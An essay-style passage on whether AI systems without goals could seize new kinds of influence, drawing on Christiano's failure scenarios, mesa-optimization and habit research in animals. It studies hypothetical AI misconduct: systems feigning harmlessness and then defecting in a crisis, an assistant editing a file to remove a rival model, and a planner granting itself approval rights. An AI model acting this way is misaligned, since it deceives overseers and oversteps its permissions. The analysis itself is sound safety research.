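# Does goal-free influence-seeking generalize to opportunities never seen in training?

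## What does it mean to seek influence without a goal?

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), influence-seeking is behaviour that tends to increase a system's later effect on the world, or the chance that people will keep, copy or consult it. It is goal-free when the system's actions are not guided by an internal state that represents the influence or anything the influence would help to obtain. Such a state is called a goal representation. Ivy covers a wall without one, unlike a politician who seeks office because she wants it. People disagree about when a system really has a goal representation and when observers merely find it useful to describe the system that way.

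Training and market competition can favour behaviour that gains influence, whether or not the behaviour serves a goal. The dispute is about how far goal-free influence-seeking generalizes. An AI system may eventually meet a novel opportunity, a way of gaining influence that was absent from the situations that shaped its behaviour. On one view, a system without goals will not take such an opportunity, because nothing in the system connects the opportunity with the influence it would bring.

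### How training keeps a behaviour

Anthropic, which builds AI assistants, describes them in *Persona selection model* as "grown" from data, whereas engineers write ordinary software line by line. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of a text. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the system acts and receives a score called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers in the system's neural network to make high-scoring actions more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that turns what the system observes into actions.

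In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the adjustment after a single action is

Δθ ∝ R · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ is the set of numbers in the network, s is the situation, a is the action, R is the reward, and πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to that action in that situation. The formula shifts each number in the direction that would have made the action more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward. It uses one situation, one action and one reward, and does not include the reason for the action or any situation the system never met.

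*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a circuit for picking up trash. When the system detects trash near the centre of its field of view, the circuit makes grabbing more likely. If grabbing then brings reward, training strengthens the circuit. The result is a habit, meaning a learned link from cue to action that does not depend on the expected outcome. The system needs no concept of a clean room. *Reward is not the optimization target* makes the general point that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and need not become something the agent aims at.

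The same can happen with influence. Suppose an office assistant sometimes ends an answer by offering more help, and users who accept the offer give higher ratings. Training strengthens the tendency to make the offer, and people come to consult the assistant more, even if nothing in the assistant represents that outcome.

Training of this sort is one form of selection, meaning any process that keeps or strengthens behaviours according to their results. Natural selection is another, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses it to show how elaborate goal-free behaviour can become. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of grazing animals, infects an ant and drives it to the top of a blade of grass, where a cow or sheep eats it. The fluke can do this without any idea of a cow, because its ancestors affected ants in this way and left more descendants. Hendrycks argues that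 AI systems likewise "need not intend to maximize their fitness" to behave as though they did.

An experiment on language models comes close to isolating the mechanism. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had populations of twenty agents do arithmetic with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on the same model and differed only in their system prompt, the instructions a model receives before its task. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. One market fined wrong answers, while another charged for every token (a word or word fragment) of output and did not penalize errors. The agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory. Even so, in the market that charged for output, mean output length fell from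 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. In the market that fined errors, accuracy rose to 94%. In a comparison group where agents were removed at random, accuracy drifted upwards, if anything, so rewording alone does not explain the fall in accuracy.

In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for output, the whole final population descended from a single founding prompt. The only influence available to a prompt was more copies of itself. Terse prompts won it, though no agent could have represented the rule that favoured them. The experiment is good evidence that selection can keep influence-winning behaviour without a matching goal. But because the market never changed its task or prices during a run, the experiment doesn't show what such behaviour does when a new kind of opportunity appears.

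A distribution shift is a difference between the situations met in training and those met later. The formula includes only situations met in training, but the policy still produces some action in every other situation, using the same numbers θ. An adjustment made in one situation therefore alters behaviour in others, including many that nobody has tested. The dispute about novel opportunities is over whether these side effects can ever combine to produce a competent attempt to seize one.

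### Christiano's influence-seekers

Much of the current discussion goes back to the AI researcher Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019), which describes two ways things could go wrong without any single machine suddenly overpowering humanity. In Part I, society gets steadily better at pursuing what it can measure and loses control of what it cannot measure. Part II is about influence-seeking. Christiano uses "influence" to mean much more than persuasion, and in the comments under the essay he gave control of the military as a central example.

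Part II starts from the fact that machine learning tries out enormous numbers of policies and keeps those that score well. Once some of these policies understand the world in detail, Christiano reasons, any influence-seekers among them will score well too, because scoring well is a good way to obtain influence. He says he does not know how common they would be. They could be common because a wide variety of goals would make influence useful, while the goal the developers intended is a narrow target. But training modifies successful policies little by little, so a policy might already be doing roughly the right thing before influence-seeking became sophisticated enough to raise its score. He doubts that this safeguard would last, because at a later stage a little more influence-seeking would improve the score just as well as a slightly better grasp of the intended goal.

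In his story, the influence-seekers are useful at first. They earn money for their owners and give sensible policy advice so that more people consult them. Favouring systems that seem harmless only makes seeming harmless the best way to gain influence. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Then, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, the influence-seekers stop cooperating because it is no longer their best strategy.

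That turning point is clearly a novel opportunity, since no training run will have contained a civilisation on the edge of an unrecoverable breakdown. Christiano's systems can recognise it because he assumes from the start that they understand the world and can "adapt their behavior in order to achieve specific goals".

Christiano's replies to readers also describe influence-seeking with a goal. Erich Grunewald suspected that the argument was circular, and asked why effects on influence should matter if training responds to effects on the training objective. Christiano answered with the example of a competent policy that wants paperclips in the very long run. It reasons that a good training score will help it get paperclips, and it obtains that score, so training selects a policy with a goal and a plan. In another reply, he wrote that he worried mostly about influence-seeking that emerges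 "by virtue of selection", and less about developers specifying a goal that influence happens to be the best way to achieve. This distinction concerns where influence-seeking comes from. It does not make the account goal-free, because selection may well produce influence-seeking in the form of a goal.

The goal-free version is therefore a further step, which other writers have taken. Hendrycks does so by separating selfish behaviour from selfish intent. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* goes further and locates the danger in competitive pressure itself, which could displace human control whichever companies or machines carried out the individual steps. These accounts assume less about what goes on inside a system, but they also give up the assumption that let Christiano's systems recognise an opportunity.

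### The claim that new openings require a goal

Donald Hobson made an early form of the claim in a comment on the essay. He imagined systems that run a city's traffic lights and learn only by trial and error. They would learn to reduce jams, sometimes perversely, for instance by sending drivers in circles because a moving car does not count as part of a jam. They would not break into other cities' traffic lights. They would have to cause several crashes that were clearly their own fault before they learned to cause only crashes that someone else would be blamed for.

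Christiano himself supplied a useful contrast here. Machine learning, he wrote, mostly means either trying many things and doing more of what works, or considering many things and doing the one "that is predicted to work". Hobson's traffic lights do only the former. A full statement of the claim runs as follows:

1. Selection acts only on behaviour that a system displays.
2. Goal-free behaviour depends on cues that were present when selection shaped it.
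3. A novel opportunity lacks those cues.
4. So a system that exploits a novel opportunity must have a goal representation, and must reason from the goal to the means.

The last step has some support from the way people use the word "goal". *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* points out that when we say an agent pursues a goal, we mean to predict what it will do in new situations. The step also fits what is known about planning, the comparison of possible actions by their predicted results. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, note that planning is a particularly flexible way to solve tasks, especially compared with context-dependent heuristics (their word for habits).

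Still, the argument has gaps. Premise 1 is close to a definition, but selection is not the only thing that shapes a policy. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists other influences, which it calls implicit priors, including the text a model learned to imitate and a tendency towards simple or fast computations. Human writing is full of people who gain power by every means available, so a tactic that never came up in reinforcement learning may already be familiar to the model from thousands of examples in that text.

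The argument depends most on premise 2, and whether that premise is true depends on how broad a cue can be. A cue like "a trash-like shape in the centre of the image" will turn up in few new places, while "a user who is about to leave" will turn up almost everywhere. The conclusion also needs the word "reliably", since any system can exploit an opportunity once by accident. If selection continues after release, a population of systems might acquire a new tactic through such accidents, even though no single system was looking for it.

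How much force premise 3 has depends on the kind of novelty. Take the office assistant again, with its habit of offering further help.

An opportunity can be a new instance of a familiar kind. The assistant learned to offer further help at the end of conversations about tax and contracts. When somebody asks about beekeeping, it makes the same offer because the end of a conversation is a familiar cue, even though the topic is new. Premise 3 is false here, and the behavior can be explained without a goal.

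A new opportunity can combine familiar parts. Training also taught the assistant, in separate tasks, to create calendar entries. A company now gives it both jobs at once, and it books each user a weekly session with itself. Training rewarded each part of this behaviour in response to a cue, but never rewarded the combination. One habit may have triggered the next, since an offer of help next week looks much like a request for a calendar entry. Or the assistant may have worked out that regular sessions would lead users to consult it more. The behaviour alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

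While repairing the company's software, the assistant finds a file that determines which AI model the staff consult, and edits it so that a rival drops out. It was never rewarded for anything like this, and the edit has only its result in common with a friendly closing line. The argument was made for new kinds of means like this one. If a system did such things dependably, in many settings and by different routes, a goal representation would be the natural explanation.

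These grades have no sharp boundaries, and a human observer can misjudge which one a case belongs to. For example, the network may not distinguish the decisive file from the thousands of settings files it was rewarded for editing. Grading a case therefore requires knowing what was in the training data as well as what the network did.

### What depends on the answer

If the claim holds, goal-free systems threaten human control only through familiar channels. Developers could in principle list the ways in which training rewarded gaining influence, and watch those. But familiar channels may be enough to do serious damage. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence "without any coordinated power-seeking" by machines, because machines become more competitive than people as workers, decision-makers and companions. In one of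 their examples, a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. At every step of that process, systems are useful in the ways they were built to be. So if the claim is true, goal-free systems would not cause the sudden reversal at the end of Christiano's story, but they could still contribute to the slow decline.

If the claim fails, a common source of reassurance gets weaker. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) observes that many worries about AI, though by no means all, concern systems with goals in the external world and beliefs about how to achieve them, and that it is debatable whether a sufficiently capable system must have these. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models are not such systems. Living things must maintain themselves or die, so evolution has given them drives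 for self-maintenance. Language models produce outputs for others and take their goals from users' prompts, so in his view they lack the motives for self-preservation and dominance that stories of AI takeover assume. But it takes something like the numbered argument to conclude that a system with no goals of its own will not seek new kinds of power. Without that argument, the danger could remain even if Heylighen is right about the motives.

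Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect artificial general intelligence, AI that outdoes humans at virtually every cognitive task, to be capable of planning. Even if it were not, they argue, training selects heuristics for their usefulness, and useful heuristics may well include dangerous ways of gaining power. A defender of the claim can accept this for every situation that resembles training, where the heuristics proved useful. The objection applies to novel opportunities only if a habit formed in one kind of situation also works in another.

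## How far can a habit reach beyond the situations that formed it?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, compares two tic-tac-toe players in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. One is a lookup table that lists a move for every position on the board. The other runs minimax, a procedure that examines every possible continuation, assumes the opponent will always make the strongest reply, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. Under the normal rules, both make the same moves. If the rules change so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the minimax player still plays perfectly, but the table keeps completing rows and loses to almost anyone.

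This is weaker support than it seems for the premise that goal-free behaviour depends on cues from training. The minimax player in the example takes the rules of the game as an input, while the table takes only the board, so only the minimax player receives the changed rules. A minimax player still using the old rules would lose just as badly. The example also changes only the value of the final outcome and leaves every position on the board familiar. A novel opportunity usually involves a new route to influence, with the value of influence unchanged.

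A complete table is possible for tic-tac-toe only because the game is tiny. Each of the nine squares can hold a cross, a nought or nothing, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, many of which never occur in play. Nobody could list every conversation that an office assistant might have, so a trained network has to handle situations that no list covers, and it may do so badly. Shah wrote in 2018 that AI systems of the time were particularly poor at generalizing. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that trained agents chose poorly in states only slightly different from those they normally reached. Results that old are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that a network can resemble a lookup table, handling little beyond the situations it was trained on.

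### Between the table and the search

There are several ways for behaviour to spread to new situations without any search. The simplest is similarity. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a law for how far a learned response spreads from one stimulus x to another stimulus y:

g(x, y) = e^(−k · d(x, y))

In this formula, g is the strength of the response to y as a share of the response to x, d is the distance between x and y, and k sets how quickly the response fades with distance. If k is 1, a stimulus at distance 1 gets about 37% of the original response and one at distance 3 gets about 5%. Shepard derived the curve by imagining an animal that has found one good thing to eat and does not know how wide a range of similar things is also good. The further a second item is from the first, the fewer plausible ranges include both.

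Shepard measured distance as the animal perceives it, so two things that differ greatly physically can be close together. Likewise, a network can compute similar features from very different inputs. A habit can therefore spread to situations very different from those that formed it, whether from tax to beekeeping or from ordinary settings files to the decisive one. But this mechanism doesn't favor situations where the habit would gain influence.

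A rule over abstract features reaches further than a set of memorized responses. For example, a tic-tac-toe player might complete a row whenever it has two marks and a blank in line. It doesn't need a stored response for the particular board, and the rule would also work on a bigger grid that wasn't in its training. But if the win condition were reversed, the same rule would reliably make it lose.

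Feedback rules reach further still. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a random new direction. It senses certain chemicals and in effect compares their concentration now with that of a few seconds ago. While the concentration is rising, it tumbles less often. On average, this carries it towards higher concentrations, even in a drop of liquid unlike anything its ancestors lived in. It does this without a map, a prediction or any need to recognise the situation, because it uses only whether the concentration is rising.

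However, the bacterium is limited to following that quantity. The biochemist Julius Adler showed in the 1960s that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food. It also does not set out across poorer liquid to reach a richer patch, although it may drift there by chance.

A feedback rule could also apply to influence. For example, an assistant could vary its messages at random and repeat whatever raised the number of replies. It would find tactics that nobody had trained, without representing why they worked. The premise about cues holds only weakly here, because the cue is now a running measurement available almost everywhere.

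### Competent flight to the wrong place

Barnett, in *Malign generalization without internal search*, describes an agent that works like a switch statement in a computer program. It classifies the current state of the world, runs the actions stored for that state, and starts again. His example is a simulated lunar lander. Two flags define the landing pad, but in training the pad is also always red. The lander could therefore land using three heuristics. When red ground is to the left, it fires the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%. When red ground is to the right, it swaps the two figures, and when red ground is directly below, it fires both at 35%. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander flies smoothly into the crater.

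The lander is a thought experiment, but its failure is easy to believe because thrusters work over a crater just as they do over a pad. The lander keeps its skill but follows the cue to the wrong place. Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, in which a system in a new situation competently pursues an outcome that only coincided with the intended one in training. The name is slightly awkward here because the lander has no representation of a goal.

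The lander gains nothing from the crater. A habit applied outside the situations that formed it brings influence only if its cue happens to coincide with influence there too. So Barnett's example shows that a system without internal search (planning) can be competent and harmful in a new situation, but not that it can find new opportunities to gain influence.

Barnett also argued that the same design could become very capable if its outer loop could call on powerful subroutines, such as one that proves theorems or one that computes the fastest route to Paris. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, replied that this was just optimization with an objective picked by a switch. He thought that abilities robust enough to be dangerous probably did require optimization, but said he was quite uncertain. In response, Barnett gave the example of a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands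 heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. We can invent an objective that this person is maximizing, but it is more natural to describe the switch. Another reader asked why humans evolved to search over actions if bundles of heuristics worked equally well, but withdrew the objection on realising that Barnett allowed the subroutines to search.

This concession affects the claim about novel opportunities. A subroutine that computes a route to Paris represents an outcome and chooses steps because they lead there. The system therefore has a small goal for the length of that call, even if it has no lasting goal of gaining influence. Suppose the office assistant calls a planner to get a report approved by Friday, and the planner finds that the quickest way is to give the assistant its own approval rights. That is a new kind of means, and it increases the assistant's influence. The claim still holds,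 because a goal guided the choice, but it is less reassuring than it first seemed, because the goal was an ordinary one that somebody had asked for.

### Four tests for three delivery firms

Imagine three programs that each run a delivery firm. One is a lookup table, one follows a rule and one plans. Every morning, all three receive the same two offers, and each program accepts one. An offer states what the firm would own the next day. In training, the two offers differed in the number of either vans or warehouses, never both, and the better offer was always the one that left the firm with more.

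The first program is a table of the offers that came up in training. When it has no entry for a pair of offers, it takes whichever is listed first. The second applies the rule "take the option that leaves more resources under your control". It adds up the vans and warehouses stated in each offer and picks the larger total, so it doesn't need to predict anything. The third is a planner. It uses a world model, which is internal information sufficient to predict what follows from an action, to compare the options by how much of the city's delivery trade the firm would control a month later. All three programs make the same choices on the training offers.

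An opportunity can be new only in its surface details, as when a dealer offers electric vans and every van in training ran on diesel. Suppose one offer would leave the firm with seven vans and the other with six. The table has no entry for this case, so it picks the better offer only if that offer happens to come first. The rule's detector responds to vans whatever their fuel, so the rule picks the offer that leaves seven, as does the planner.

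The rule can handle some new combinations of vans and warehouses. For example, one offer would leave the firm with five vans and four warehouses, and the other with seven vans and one warehouse. No entry in the table covers this choice. The rule adds up the vans and warehouses in each offer and picks the first, because nine is more than eight. This is correct as long as a van and a warehouse are worth about the same and their values simply add up. But if the choice is between ten warehouses with no vans and four of each, the rule will pick the ten warehouses, and the firm will be unable to deliver anything.

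*A resource the detector does not recognise.* A firm owns a total of nine vans and warehouses. It can have either another van or the sole right to use the city's loading bays. The rule takes the van because its detector does not count loading bays towards the total. The planner takes the bays because it predicts that rival firms would then have nowhere to unload. It gets this right only because its world model includes loading bays and the fact that deliveries need them, and without that information it would take the van too.

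The rule also fails when a gain first requires a loss. The firm can keep its nine vans and warehouses, or sell five of them to help repair a bridge. The repair would open up a new district, and within a month the firm would own sixteen. The rule compares nine with four and rejects the sale. Its detector recognizes everything in the offer here, but the rule compares only the next day's holdings. A planner that looked one day ahead would reject the sale too.

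Training could patch either failure. If loading bays come up often enough, the detector may come to include them, and the rule will then pass the third test until another unfamiliar resource appears. After many profitable investments, the program may acquire a habit of accepting losses whenever an offer looks like an investment. How many new cases these patches cover depends on how broad the features are. A language model may well have a feature that responds to any position on which others depend, such as a loading bay, a licence or a password. A rule that used this feature would pass many versions of the third test, but its detector would then contain much of what a world model contains, namely which things give power over others. The rule could still fail the fourth test, because recognising a valuable position is not enough to predict which losses will lead to one.

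### When the reward loses its value

Psychologists use the outcome-devaluation test, which Adams and Dickinson developed around 1980, to separate habits from behaviour that depends on an expected outcome. Like Shah's reversed game, the test changes what the outcome is worth. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then let it eat pellets and inject it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until it no longer wants the pellets. Finally the rat gets the lever back, but no pellets arrive, so it cannot learn anything new about what pressing brings. The rat should now press less if it was pressing to get pellets, but carry on as before if the pressing is a habit.

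Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, reviews the experiments that followed. In the best-known one, published by Adams in 1982, rats earned either 100 or 500 pellets, at one pellet per press. After the nausea treatment, the rats could still press but earned no pellets. The 100-pellet rats pressed less than untreated controls, while the 500-pellet rats pressed about as much as their controls. When pressing earned pellets again, both treated groups pressed less, so the heavily trained rats had also learned to dislike the pellets but had not used that knowledge in the earlier test.

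Another test reverses the link between action and reward. In a 1998 experiment by Dickinson and others, rats received free sucrose solution from time to time, but pressing one of their two levers delayed it. Rats that had earlier earned 120 rewards on each lever reduced their pressing of the lever that delayed the sucrose, but rats that had earned 360 on each did not.

Repetition alone does not explain when goal-directed actions become habits. Adams also had rats press about as often as the 500-pellet group for only 100 pellets. Those that did this over two days were still sensitive to the devaluation, and those that took ten days were not. Colwill and Rescorla's rats, trained on more than one response and more than one reward, stayed sensitive to the value of the reward even after long training. Iguchi's *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017) found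 sensitivity after eight days of training, but none after two or sixteen. Delamater's *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity* compared rats that had practised a sequence of actions for 20 or 60 days and found the two groups equally goal-directed on the overall measure, so smooth, automatic performance can still depend on its goal.

In 1985, Dickinson proposed an explanation for much of this. While a rat is still learning, its pressing rate varies, and its pellets arrive faster or slower as a result. Once it presses at a steady rate, it no longer experiences that connection, and its pressing becomes independent of the outcome. Pressing faster brings more pellets when rewards depend on the number of presses, but changes little when they depend mainly on elapsed time. Consistent with Dickinson's explanation, after equal amounts of training, only the rats rewarded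 by number of presses responded to devaluation. Nelson's experiments also fit the explanation, since heavily trained rats became sensitive to the reward's value when he changed the reward schedule or the size of the reward.

When Coutureau and Killcross temporarily inactivated part of the prefrontal cortex in rats overtrained to press a lever, the rats went back to adjusting their behaviour to the value of the reward. They had still known about the outcome, but something had kept that knowledge from guiding their pressing. Habitual behaviour is therefore poor evidence that an animal lacks a goal representation. The same caution should apply to an AI system whose behaviour looks habitual in one set of tests.

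The overtraining effect has proved much harder to produce in people. Only one study, with 31 participants, had found it when *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five new attempts. The last two followed the earlier study's procedure as closely as possible.

| Task | People | Amount of training | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
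| Press a foot pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue | Experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
| Press a foot pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue | Instructions announced that some coins now cost points |
| Press a key for M&Ms or corn chips | 64 | On average 1,897 or 8,642 presses | Participants ate their fill of one snack |
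| Press a key for M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | On average 2,105 or 11,407 presses | Participants ate their fill of one snack |

People generally adjusted well. In the shock experiment, they cut their responses by 74% on average on the disconnected side and by 2% on the live side. None of the five experiments showed that more training made people less sensitive to the change in value. The noise experiment came closest to showing a difference between groups (p = 0.062), but the people with the most training were, if anything, more flexible than those in the middle group.

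de Wit and colleagues are careful about what follows. Participants did keep responding a little for outcomes they no longer wanted, so some habits may have formed without growing stronger. The training may also have been too short. The authors mention a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range from 18 to 254. A later experiment, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, used a game on people's phones and did find that longer training produced habits. Oddly, the most engaged players, who had the most practice and the most rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed.

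Time pressure brings out habits more clearly, at least in some tasks. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which one group practised matching four symbols to four keys for 4,000 trials, and another for only about 40. Everyone then learned a new version with two of the keys swapped. When people had to answer very fast, the heavily practised group slipped back to the old keys more often. With more than 600 milliseconds to respond, the extra practice made no difference, because people still had the habit but had time to override it.

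*Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) found this pattern again with swapped keys. In a devaluation task, by contrast, habitual responses became more common as people had longer to prepare. The tests are also in dispute. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that if an experiment does not reduce the value of a reward enough, goal-directed actions can look like habits. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, report that reversing the link between action and reward does not reveal trained habits in people either. The rat results are fairly secure for a single lever and a single reward, but they do not establish that practice generally replaces goals with habits.

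Devaluation experiments test whether a habit persists after its result has lost its value. They don't address novel opportunities, where the question is whether a habit extends to new ways of getting a result that is still valuable. The closest evidence concerns changes of place and cue. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe, people who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there even when it was stale. In a meeting room, habit strength made no such difference. *Stimulus control of habits* reports habits in rats that were both insensitive to the reward's value and specific to their own cue. Both findings favour the premise that habits stop where their cues stop. But a cinema is a very concrete cue, and neither study tested a habit tied to something as general as "a user who is about to leave".

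### The wasp at the burrow

The story of the digger wasp has probably done more than any experiment to persuade people that mindless behaviour fails as soon as circumstances change. A female wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, comes out and pulls the cricket in. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. In the engineer Dean Wooldridge's 1963 version, this once happened forty times in a row. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for about thirty years.

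Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, went back to the sources and found mixed results from the start. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879, tried the same trick on another colony of the same species. After two or three rounds, a wasp there seized the cricket by its antennae and took it straight in, and her neighbours soon did the same. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a wasp of an American species, which stopped making the extra visit after four displacements on two of the days and after seven on another. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his apparent source, a popular biology book from 1931, mentions it right after Fabre's. Most later writers relied on Wooldridge.

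In the most systematic study, from 1985, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps by moving the prey to 15 different positions around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the burrow visit all 15 times. Ten stopped repeating it and dragged the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition made sense for the wasp, because prey can easily get stuck in the burrow if a wasp pulls it in backwards. In another species, Walter Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so a wasp that skips it has to find another way to turn.

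Keijzer's evidence is a good reason to stop using the wasp as proof that insect behavior is rigid, but it does not show that the wasps that broke the loop had a goal in mind. A routine that weakens slightly with each failure would also let a wasp break the loop after a few rounds. The Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends, who saw as many as twenty repetitions in one species, proposed a similar explanation, in which an internal state makes a small set of actions available and the wasp can switch between them without leaving that state.

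The hardest case to explain this way is Teschner's wasp number 91. She nested on a steep sandy slope, where caterpillars tend to slide away even when no experimenter moves them. Six times she brought her caterpillar up to the entrance, turned round, and was too slow to catch it. On the seventh attempt she gripped it in the middle instead of at the front, dragged it above the hole, and held it back with her legs while she turned. Teschner took this as evidence that some individuals can develop new strategies. But the wasp may instead have combined a grip and a way of braking that she already used elsewhere, much as the delivery rule adds vans to warehouses. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what else she had done on that slope.

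## Why might training on varied situations produce internal search and goals?

Training could extend the delivery firm's rule to count loading bays if they came up often enough. But each such addition takes some training, and a system that faces thousands of kinds of situation would need many of them. At some point, it may take less training to produce a single procedure that works out what to do in each situation.

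Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into two arguments in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for network settings that score well. If the resulting network is also an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer. The definition requires both internal search and a represented goal, and much of the later disagreement is about whether the two occur together.

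### Tuning or search

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, each of which halves the number of candidates left. Ten bits are enough to single out one policy among 1,024. Suppose training has P bits to spend. It can use them for tuning, which prepares good behaviour in advance, or it can build a search procedure that finds good actions once the system is in a situation. A procedure that contributes x bits whenever it runs costs f(x) bits to build. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning, and training has to spread them over N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Every situation then gets a total of

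(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. The model assumes that training arrives at the x that makes this total largest, with f(x) no greater than P. Variety dilutes tuning, because N divides the first term. It doesn't dilute search, because the same procedure runs in full every time.

For example, let P be 100 and f(x) be x², so that each further bit of search takes more bits than the last. The total changes with x at the rate 1 − 2x/N, so it peaks at x = N/2. But x cannot exceed 10, because search has then used all 100 bits.

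| Situations (N) | Best x (bits of search) | Bits of tuning per situation | Total | Total with tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 99.75 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 4 | 2 | 24 | 26 | 25 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

With four situations, the best system relies mostly on habit, and search adds only one bit to what tuning alone could do. With twenty, the best system relies entirely on search, and adding more situations no longer lowers performance. In this model, an opportunity that never came up in training would get no tuning, but search would still contribute its ten bits.

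Its most doubtful assumption is that every situation needs a completely different policy. The office assistant's habit of offering more help works for tax, contracts and beekeeping. If twenty situations fall into four groups, and one policy works for each group, then N is 4 and the best system goes back to 24 bits of tuning and 2 of search. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the definition of N is vague, because an environment can keep the same broad features while its details change completely. Variety favours search only when it changes which actions work, and a thousand new topics of conversation may change that very little.

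Training must also be able to produce search. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, changes a network in small steps that each tend to improve the score, but a search procedure may not help until many of its parts are in place. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability. For example, suppose instead that f(x) is 50 + x², so that the first 50 bits build machinery that does nothing by itself. With N = 20, a system without search gets 5 bits per situation, and a system that puts everything into search gets about 7.1. But a system with half the machinery gets only 3.75, so a training process that accepted only improvements would not get from habits to search.

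Language models may already have much of what internal search requires. People plan, so a model that learns to predict human writing has to predict the results of planning. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a system able to reason about other optimizers could probably reuse the same machinery to optimize for itself. The objection that training may not find internal search is therefore stronger for a network trained from scratch than for one that has already learned from human text.

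Evolution is the only selection process we know to have produced search. Plants rely on responses that evolution tuned, but humans can work out what to do on the spot, and have done things with no evolutionary precedent, such as building computers. Yet humans mostly don't aim to spread their genes, and some choose to have no children. Natural selection thus produced search that exploits new opportunities, guided by goals that differ from what selection favoured. Hubinger and colleagues present this as an analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they don't expect the comparison to hold up under close scrutiny.

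### A solver shorter than its solution

The compression argument for internal search doesn't depend on varied training. Training tends to favour simple policies, and a search procedure can be a very short way to encode complicated behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a long maze. If the route passes a thousand junctions, each with two exits, a policy that lists the turns has to store a thousand choices, while a program that can solve any maze stays the same length however big the maze is. If training selects the shorter policy, it will produce a solver that also works in other mazes, even if it only ever used one. This claim about what training puts inside a system is separate from the idea that a goal is a compact way for an observer to describe the system.

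However, a short and general policy need not search. Someone who keeps one hand on the wall will get out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer wall, without comparing routes or knowing where the exit is. This very short rule works by feedback, much as *E. coli* finds food. It can fail if some walls are separate from the rest, because the walker may circle them for ever. Compression therefore favours search only where no shorter rule works.

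Program length is also the wrong measure when running time is scarce. One of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it at random until it is in order, which is too slow for more than a handful of items. A typical network does a limited amount of computation for each piece of output but may store habits in billions of numbers. These conditions favour stored answers. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that a penalty on length should encourage mesa-optimizers, while a penalty on running time should discourage them. They add that evolution shapes a brain only indirectly, through DNA, which puts pressure on the brain's design to be compact. Gradient descent sets each number in a network directly, so it doesn't create that pressure.

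The objection about running time has weakened since 2019. Hubinger and colleagues expected that a system could search more if it could save and recall intermediate results, and current language models do so when they write out long chains of reasoning before acting. Habits are still quicker than search in situations that come up often, so even a system that can search may not search much.

### What variety does to small networks

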